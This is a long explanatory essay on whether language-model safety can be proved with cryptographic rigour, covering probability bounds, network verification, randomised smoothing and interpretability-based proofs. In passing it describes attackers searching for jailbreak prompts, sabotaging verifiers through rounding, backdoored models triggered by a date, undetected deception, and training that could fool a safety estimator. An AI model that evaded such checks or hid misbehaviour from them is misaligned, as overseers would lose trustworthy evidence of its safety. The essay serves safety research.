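| "No, sorry…" | The answer ends here with 0.30 | 0.60 to 1 |
| "No, sorry." | The checker accepts it | 0.90 to 1 |
| "Yes…" | The answer ends here with 0.04 and continues with 0.01 | 0.90 to 1 |
| "Yes." | The checker rejects it | 0.90 to 0.96 |

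After four runs of the model, acceptable answers account for 0.90 of the probability and unacceptable ones for 0.04. The remaining 0.06 is unresolved. It includes the 0.01 for longer answers that begin with "Yes", since "Yes, as store credit" would be acceptable. The chance of an acceptable answer is therefore at least 0.90, if all the unresolved answers are unacceptable, and at most 0.96, if they are all acceptable.

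These limits are sound, meaning they are certain to hold even if they are loose, with no 5% chance that an unlucky sample makes them wrong. Further steps can only narrow the interval, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that taking the most probable item first is the most efficient order. To resolve everything with a probability above some threshold, any method of this kind must run the model on every partial answer above that threshold, and theirs runs it on no others.

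The researchers tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights on three tasks. In one, the models could reveal real email addresses from Enron's email archive. In another, they completed code at a point where an insecure line was likely, and in the third they continued sentences that invited toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, which included instructions meant to make the model misbehave. The researchers called a prompt risky if they could prove that the chance of an acceptable answer was below 90%, and safe if they could prove it was at least 90%.

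On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 279 of the 300 prompts risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one safe, leaving 20 undecided. A program that draws random answers and adds up their exact probabilities proved only 34 prompts risky, although it ran the model more than four times as often, because it generated every answer in full and repeated answers added nothing to its total. Across the five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as random drawing did on this task, but only 1.2 times as many on the coding task.

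Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search a similar tree but look only for harmful answers, using patterns in the model's internal activity to decide where to look. Their result holds even if those patterns are unreliable, because they count only the harmful answers they find. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 model about making an explosive, a small random sample contained no harmful answers, so the failure rate could have been anything from zero to 26%. With the same amount of computation and a fairly low temperature, their search proved that the rate was at least 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴, or about 2⁻¹¹¹.

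This is an exact statement about a language model on the scale of cryptographic probabilities, but it gives only a lower bound on the failure rate. A cryptographer needs to show that the chance of failure is at most some tiny number, while Nazeri and colleagues show that it is at least some tiny number, so their method can prove a prompt risky but never safe. Wadhwa and colleagues also compared the two methods on 50 prompts per task with similar computing budgets, and BEAVER proved more prompts risky in all four comparisons. On the toxicity task with a Gemma model, for example, it proved 47 prompts risky, compared with 20 for the other method.

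BEAVER gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, but that limit is never smaller than the unresolved probability. On the coding task with the smallest model, the average unresolved probability was still 15% after about 6,000 runs per prompt. A limit of 2⁻⁶⁸ would require the program to resolve all but 2⁻⁶⁸ of the probability. Longer answers make this harder because the probability spreads over more wordings. The tests allowed answers of at most 32 tokens, or about two sentences.

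Good behaviour can be especially hard to confirm. BEAVER can often reject an answer as soon as a toxic phrase appears, but it can accept an answer only once it is complete. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 301 cases on the toxicity task, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, yet BEAVER could prove only one of the answers safe. The model had so many ways to word a refusal that each was too improbable for BEAVER to examine.

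The bounds are also only as reliable as the probabilities and the checker. When the researchers repeated a run, between three and six of the 300 verdicts changed because the server reported slightly different probabilities. A deterministic server would remove that problem, but if the checker mistakes a toxic sentence for a harmless one, BEAVER will still count it as acceptable.

### The adversary chooses the prompt

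Most of the difficulty remains even without randomness. Wadhwa and colleagues also ran the smallest model at temperature zero, where each prompt has exactly one answer, so BEAVER could decide every case. The model still wrote insecure code for 85 of the 300 prompts and toxic text for 31. These results are certain, but they apply only to the prompts tested.

To extend their results to more prompts, the researchers combined BEAVER with the Clopper-Pearson interval. For the toxicity task, they built a collection of 5,000 prompts from 50 requests and many variations of the instructions around them, then drew their 300 prompts from it at random. BEAVER proved 279 of the 300 risky for Llama-3.3-70B, so the researchers could be 95% confident that it would prove between 89.5% and 95.6% of the whole collection risky. This statement combines certainty about each sampled prompt with a statistical estimate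 for the collection. It doesn't cover prompts outside the collection, which an attacker could write.

A cryptographic guarantee would have to cover the worst prompt the attacker could choose:

for every prompt x, Pr[bad answer | x] ≤ δ

A low average over a collection of prompts does not establish this. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Suppose a developer proved that only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them produces bomb instructions. A random prompt would almost never do so, but 10⁴⁹⁰⁰ prompts would still work. The attacker needs only one of them, and can search for it with programs that start from a failed attempt and keep whatever changes bring the model closer to complying. Having so many possible prompts therefore helps the attacker, whereas having many possible keys protects a cipher because only one key is right.

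Checking every prompt one by one would take too long. On the coding and toxicity tasks, BEAVER took four to five seconds per prompt when it processed many at once. At that speed, it could check all the one-token prompts in about five days, but all the two-token prompts would take about 1,400 years and all the three-token prompts about 140 million years.

The adversary in the encryption game also has an enormous choice of messages, but a reduction works the same way for any pair they pick. A similar guarantee for a language model would need an argument that covers every prompt at once. The weights are the place to look for one, because they stay the same whatever the attacker types.

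## Can a network's behaviour be proved from its weights?

Exact limits on the probability of a bad answer still apply to one prompt at a time. Neural network verification deals with whole sets of inputs. A user chooses a set X and a property that the output should have, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X, the output f(x) has the property,

where f is the function that the network computes with its trained weights. If the property fails somewhere in X, the verifier may find a counterexample instead. For a network that recognises road signs, X could contain every image that differs from a certain photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and the property could be that the network still answers "stop sign". Like a cryptographic definition, this limits what an adversary may submit but assumes nothing about how they choose it.

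### A small network by hand

The simplest verifiers replace every number in the network with an interval that must contain it. This is easy for additions and multiplications, which make up most of the work. Many networks also use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a tiny network with two ReLU units and an input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

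Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation bounds y between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but loose, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The calculation includes the case where both terms are 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting the problem by the sign of x removes the error. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and the first is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the second is between 0 and 1. Either way, y is between 0 and 1, which is the exact range. But a network with n ReLU units may need a separate case for every combination of signs, up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, the maximum is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

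### The aircraft networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) nevertheless verified networks of that size. They worked on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers describing the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft, and either advises a turn or reports that there is no conflict. They proved, for example, that certain networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier methods had only verified networks about a tenth as large.

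Their program treats the network as a system of linear equations and inequalities, without first deciding whether each ReLU unit passes its input through or outputs zero. It searches for a solution that breaks the property, repairs violated constraints as it goes, and splits a unit into two cases only when repairs fail. Most units never need splitting. The proof didn't require anyone to explain why the weights produce good advice, so it is possible to prove properties of a network that is learned and opaque.

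Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns each logic puzzle into a network whose ReLU units compute whether a choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that.

This result concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it implies that any given verifier will fail on some networks, but not that it will fail on a particular one. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks built from logic puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the programs solved all of them. For much the same reason, cryptographers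 do not base ciphers on NP-completeness alone. A cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key, and NP-completeness only implies that hard cases exist.

### Bounds that remember the input

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, replaces intervals with straight lines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out the method. If the input x of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

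λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the tiny network, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels because the bounds are still written in terms of the original input, and the result is exact without any splitting. The lower limit depends on the slopes. If both slopes are equal, the terms cancel again and y is at least 0. If the first unit has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of 0, the limit is only y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. The program therefore adjusts the slopes step by step, much as training adjusts weights. The bound remains valid even if the slopes are poorly chosen, though it is looser.

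The advantage of linear bounds over intervals grows with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear bounds inside small networks with intervals, the final bounds changed by about 2.5 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one.

Linear bounds also leave errors in larger networks, so α,β-CROWN combines them with a search called branch and bound. It splits one ReLU unit into its two cases and recalculates the bounds for each. It then discards the cases where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. A graphics chip can process thousands of cases at once. On the aircraft networks, α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties, while a deliberately simple competitor that used linear bounds without splitting proved 54.

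### What verifiers can prove in 2026

In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries. Second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The table gives the winner's results on some of the networks.

| Networks | Weights | Input numbers | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
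|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Early verifiers took from seconds to days on the aircraft queries and never finished some of them. In 2026, three programs answered all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

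VGG16, the largest network, is the only one for which verifiers proved every query. For each query, they had to prove that an image keeps its label when certain pixels, from a single one up to the whole image, are altered slightly. The vision transformers were much harder to verify, although they have less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The team that supplied these transformers had made them unusually shallow and narrow to give verifiers a chance of success, and the queries allowed each colour value to change by only one step out of 255.

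One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. But a false claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed, because the designers of the queries had already removed the images for which an attack could find a counterexample. The judges penalised ACT for ten wrong answers on other networks, and even the winner received one penalty for a wrong answer. Verifiers are complicated programs that have bugs, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

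### Proofs about real numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in the common 32-bit format. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that contain a hidden sum like this and behave well if it is 1 and badly if it is 0. A proof of good behaviour can then be correct for the mathematical network even though the program people use behaves badly. The attack worked against every verifier they tested.

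Without a saboteur, rounding matters mainly when an output lies very close to the limit. It also causes trouble for the competition's judges, because a counterexample may disappear when another program recomputes the output. They now accept that a counterexample refutes another team's proof only if it breaks the property exactly in one fixed reference program.

Engineers can close this gap. Interval arithmetic covers the rounded result if the verifier is given the order of the operations, and the deterministic servers described earlier keep that order fixed. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a multiple of one small unit and the rounding error has a known limit.

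### From image classifiers to language models

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the BEAVER tests, has about 500 times as many weights as VGG16 and over 900,000 times as many as the largest of the vision transformers. The verifier also has to store its own bounds alongside the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two graphics chips, which cut peak memory use by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds. In the search phase, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights. Engineers have overcome many such limits when training large models, and may do so here too.

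Attention makes it hard to prove tight bounds for transformers, and more memory does not make the bounds tighter. Attention is the step that sets how much each token draws on every other token. It gives each token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one, so a change in one score affects every share. If a verifier knows only an interval for each of K scores, the worst case has every score at one end of its interval, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations to check. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved in *Vertex-Softmax* that only K + 1 combinations need checking once the tokens are sorted by their effect on the output.

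On a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones by dividing each image into 49 patches, this raised the share of images with a proof from 46.5% to 92.5%. But in artificial tests of attention alone, the method proved 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more, and a real prompt can contain thousands. The strongest attacks on the longer inputs still failed on average, so many of the unproved properties were probably true. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also showed that this bound is the tightest possible from the score intervals alone. A tighter one would have to use how the scores depend on each other.

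In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported certificates for the whole of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The certificates depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and then doubled. No attack they tried contradicted a certificate, but the true error could still exceed the doubled estimate. They also proved an upper limit on the error, but on a small test network this limit was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. On full-sized language models, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

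How loose the bounds are depends partly on how the network is built. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), researchers have proved that a network's behaviour can be closely matched by another network that interval bounds can verify precisely, though constructing it probably takes exponential time. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory. Interval bounds remain useful for texts of any length in some of these designs but quickly become useless in others.

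Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks is a recent image classifier trained in this way for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. It labels 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% of the test images keep the right label under any change of up to two steps out of 255 in each colour value. For changes of up to eight steps, the corresponding figures for a similar network were only 57% and 35%. Another approach limits how fast the output can change anywhere. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this weakens the selective attention that makes transformers useful and yields certificates too small to justify the loss.

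### Randomised smoothing

There is a way to avoid both the size of the network and the looseness of the bounds. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, run the classifier on each copy and take the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading answer A has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has at most p_B, the vote cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

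R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius R is 0.64.

Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If the network answers A for 90% of the cloud, then in the worst case the region where it answers A ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the image, which is a distance of 0.64. When the image reaches it, half of the cloud lies on each side and the vote is tied. No other shape of region could produce a tie sooner. The argument uses only the network's answers, so it works for a network of any size.

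The developer has to estimate p_A by sampling, and an unlucky sample could make the certificate wrong. They can greatly reduce this risk by claiming a slightly smaller radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, they can claim a radius of 3.8σ with a 0.1% risk of error. Reducing the risk to 2⁻⁶⁸, the chance of finding the cipher key in the earlier example, only shrinks the radius to 3.3σ. Proving by tests that a model fails no more often than 2⁻⁶⁸ would take an enormous sample, but here the sample only has to show that p_A is well above one half. Smoothing can thus combine a defined adversary, a formal proof and a failure probability as small as those in cryptography.

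However, the method proves only a modest property. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. That radius covers changing one colour value in one pixel by up to half its range, or every colour value in the image by up to a third of a step on a 255-step scale. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes, along with several negative results about the method. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, which needs many runs for each answer, and not to the original network.

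### Small changes to a text

Imperceptible changes to the pixels in an image of a stop sign do not change which sign it shows, so the label should stay the same. In text, changing one word can change the correct answer. The answer to "Can a six-month-old eat honey?" is no, because honey can give babies botulism, but the answer to "Can a six-year-old eat honey?" is yes. Smoothing can be adapted to text by randomly deleting or replacing words, which would certify that the model's answer stays the same when any one word changes. But a certificate that covered both honey questions would prove that the model answers one of them wrongly. A paraphrase can also change every word and still deserve the same answer.

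Verifiers for text usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the changes they certify reach only 3 to 7% of the way to the nearest different token. The certified region around a prompt therefore contains no other text, so the certificate covers no change that a user could make by typing.

Ladner and Althoff instead build a region for each word from the embeddings of its synonyms. This set contains real alternative sentences, but GPT-2 failed the test in 21% of cases, because replacing a single word with a listed synonym changed its most likely next token. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since few synonyms are exact. For the competition's sentence classifiers, a separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that takes them as input. The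 input set is the smallest box that holds a sentence and its generated paraphrases. Many of the 662 counterexamples may be points in the box that match no sentence. A proof also doesn't cover any paraphrase that falls outside the box.

Guarantees in one direction are easier to define. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed running a safety filter on a prompt and on every version made by removing up to a fixed number of tokens from the end, then blocking the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter recognises a harmful request, this method will still block it after an attacker appends a meaningless string of up to that many tokens, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise, and the method may block some harmless prompts.

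A proof that a model never gives bomb instructions would have to cover every prompt. That set is easy to define, since each position can hold any token. The main obstacle to a proof is loose bounds, because a region that holds the embeddings of a whole vocabulary at every position is vastly larger than any that verifiers can handle in a transformer. Current models would also fail verification, because attackers keep finding prompts that elicit the instructions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends sets with more structure, such as all texts that fit a formal pattern.

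Size is the most ordinary of the three difficulties, and more chips and better software can reduce it. Loose bounds would remain even with unlimited memory. A verifier could eliminate them by repeatedly splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can double with every unit unless some knowledge of how the network works shows which ones to skip. Even an instant, exact verifier would not be enough for questions like the one about honey, because nobody has a definition of the texts that should get the same answer comparable to the range of distances that the engineers of the aircraft networks could use to define "far away".

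## Would understanding what the network has learned make proofs feasible?

Verifiers treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations, and much of their work is ruling out combinations of internal values that never occur. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do and how they produce its behaviour. The most ambitious kind of interpretability, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer the weights into an algorithm that a person can follow.

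Understanding what a network has learned could shorten a proof by showing which cases are alike. Suppose a network adds up four prices. If a verifier can tell from its weights that it treats all four positions identically, one check covers all 24 orders of four different prices. Otherwise, the verifier has to consider each order separately or assume the worst case.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

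Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

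The researchers used one network's weights to work out how it finds the answer, and measurements on the other networks were consistent with this explanation. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one lower. In the sequence 12, 40, 5, 39, for example, 40 receives about 77% of the attention, 39 receives nearly all the rest, and 12 and 5 receive almost none. The network then copies the numbers into its output scores in those proportions, so 40 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers has little effect. The last number can also affect the output through a path that bypasses attention, but only slightly.

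A proof that uses none of this consists of running the network on every sequence. There are 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, so a computer can do it. For sequences of ten numbers instead of four, it would take more than a billion billion runs.

Gross and colleagues found a much shorter proof by using the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the sequence 17, 5, 40, 12, for example, they proved that the network must be right if it is right on certain simplified versions. These versions keep 40 as the largest number and 12 in last place, and contain at most one other number. Two of them are 17, 17, 40, 12 and 5, 5, 40, 12, and the effect of mixing 17 and 5 lies between the effects of these two. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and only slowly with the length of the sequence. Lengthening the sequence from four numbers to ten would multiply the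 work by about six. This "cubic" proof needed roughly four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and it guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For instance, if the largest number is 40, a proof can group all the numbers far below it, which receive almost no attention, and assume the least favourable of them is present. The researchers wrote 100 proofs of this shorter kind. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the 151 networks.

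| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof that groups small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without correcting for shared inputs | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified direct path, with a general-purpose limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The correction for shared inputs addresses the problem interval bounds had in the tiny network with two ReLU units. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 points when the last number is even and 0 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. Moving the second part's average for each last number into the first part restores the correct total. The researchers knew where this would help because, in explaining the network, they had worked out which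 parts depend on which numbers.

Proofs also got better as the explanation fitted the network more closely. Some proofs replace the attention scores with the simple pattern "larger numbers get more attention", and these tended to guarantee more when the network's real scores were closer to that pattern. But the relationship was loose. Even for the type of proof where it was clearest, closeness to the pattern accounted for only 41% of the variation in the strength of the guarantees.

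Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Other researchers' earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

### Small errors that add up

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the networks follow the simple algorithm only approximately. Once a proof has accounted for the main pattern, small numbers are left over that seem to have no pattern. In practice they mostly cancel out, so they do little harm, but a proof must cover the case where they don't.

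If a thousand errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum is 10. In a deep network, later layers can also amplify the errors of earlier ones. The attention scores in the largest-number networks come from multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

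They called this problem compounding structureless errors, and they suspect that in many networks no short argument can show why the errors don't build up. If so, opacity is only part of the difficulty. Researchers could understand a network's algorithm completely and still be left with errors that have no structure to understand. They could measure these errors exactly by multiplying out the matrices, but that would require the long calculation that the explanation was meant to avoid.

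### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is trying to develop a method for producing such guarantees. Its researchers use heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from a system's structure by treating the system's parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

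In the tiny network with the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), suppose x is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each unit is then active half the time. Someone who knows only this would treat the units as independent and estimate that both are active a quarter of the time. They would revise the estimate to zero after noticing that the units receive opposite inputs. A heuristic argument is always open to this kind of revision, which a valid proof never needs.

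*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates how the method also differs from sampling. Suppose we give each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, and we want the average score. We check 1,000 random numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling would put the average at 40/1,000 = 0.04. ARC's estimator instead treats the scores of the unchecked numbers as canceling out, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero.

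If the scores behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 1/√2³⁰ ≈ 0.00003 of zero, whereas the average of 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03. The heuristic estimate is then about a thousand times as accurate for the same work. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies a limit on the true average's distance from zero that is almost as good as the coin-toss figure. ARC does not require a proof of such a limit before it makes an estimate. It assumes that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that someone could find and add to the argument.

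ARC has turned this into a conjecture that, for every type of neural network and every level of precision, some method of calculating from the weights is at least as good as sampling, on average over random weights. It now has such a method for simple networks without attention. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and uses the weights to calculate each layer's averages, spread and finer statistics from those of the layer before. It estimates the network's average output with less computation than sampling needs. ARC also reports fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling for averages of random products.

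These results concern networks with random weights, but training gives the weights structure. ARC hopes to record that structure as training creates it and feed it to the estimator. An ARC researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC wants to watch the training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell from the code how it works, and the same might be possible for a network's weights.

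### Estimating rare outputs

The centre mainly aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is usually too small to show up in a sample. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He and a colleague tested several methods for estimating how often random input text would make a transformer with one to four layers choose a particular unlikely token.

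One of their methods splits the model's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. The program runs the model on n random inputs and combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial states. Ten thousand runs yield 100 million states, and the program counts how many would produce the rare token. This worked better than plain sampling, but *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that it did not outperform red-teaming, which here means searching for inputs that produce the rare behaviour. The centre argues that the work is still worth continuing because in some situations such a search cannot succeed even in theory.

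A heuristic estimate of 2⁻⁶⁸ would differ from a sound bound of 2⁻⁶⁸ because nothing limits how wrong the estimate might be. Cryptographers also make heuristic assumptions, such as the independence of the key material in the AES proofs, but that is one stated assumption about a fixed and much-studied design, while ARC would need new assumptions for each trained network. ARC also plans to train models until the estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably low. Training could lower the estimate by making the model safer or by producing weights for which the estimate is wrong, so the estimator would have to stay accurate even when models are trained against it.

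### How much researchers now understand

Researchers understand language models much better than they did a few years ago. One approach is to train models that are easier to interpret. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described small transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They could then isolate the few parts that did a simple job. For example, one network detects an opening quotation mark in a line of code, records whether it is single or double, and uses attention to copy that type to the end of the string. The zeros also help with proofs, because a missing connection cannot contribute any error. But these models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and the researchers found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

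Ordinary models may be more readable than most researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting their positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He disputed the standard view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The best-known example of such mixing was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many neurons that appear mixed developed from one idea. For example, one that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

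Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak responses are included. Two other papers support the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from the artificial features that researchers had been extracting. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons like this are active in unrelated contexts, but a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in only about 1% or fewer of the sampled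 cases.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model and tested them. When they switched off a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based only on its description, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect replacement could have repaired. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs to zero at each step raised the model's average prediction error by just 2.9%.

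That last result is more encouraging for explaining the model than for proving things about it. The weak outputs are small errors that could add up on an unusual prompt, and an average is little guide to how large they might become. The number of strong outputs also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

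An explanation can also sound right without describing anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the usual statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Compact proofs offer a safeguard. Researchers can turn an explanation into a proof, then judge the explanation by how much accuracy the proof guarantees and how little computation it needs (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025). An explanation that only sounds right will produce a weak guarantee or a long proof.

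### Mostly right is not enough

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not detect deceptive AI with high reliability. The tools make errors and leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot tell whether there was none or the tools missed it. He recommends interpretability as one line of defence among several. In December 2025 Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, and attributed it largely to urgent safety work, such as investigating models that have misbehaved. Anthropic's shift is therefore only weak evidence that full understanding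 is out of reach.

Nanda's argument is about finding deception, but it applies even more strongly to proofs. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with a positive and a negative output, so if 2 to 4% of these outputs are unexplained, that leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000. An explanation of the rest can be very useful for predicting the model's usual behavior. A guarantee against an adversary also needs a limit on what the unexplained part could do, because the adversary can search for the prompts on which that part matters most.

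The largest-number networks show how an explanation can be right and still have exceptions. They copy the number that gets the most attention, but the copying is reliable only for numbers above about 6. The explanation doesn't establish that the networks correctly answer the 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences containing only numbers from 0 to 6. Random testing would hit one of these about once in 7,000 tries. Here the researchers could find the exceptions by examining a table of 64 rows. The theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%, which limits the number of wrong answers but doesn't identify which sequences produce them. That limit is almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, although the networks actually got about 13,000 wrong on average.

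In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how often the usual methods of finding circuits miss exceptions. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly does a particular job. Researchers commonly find one by removing parts of the network one at a time and checking on sample inputs that the output stays about the same. Hadad and colleagues instead gave the circuit and the full network the same input and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a region.

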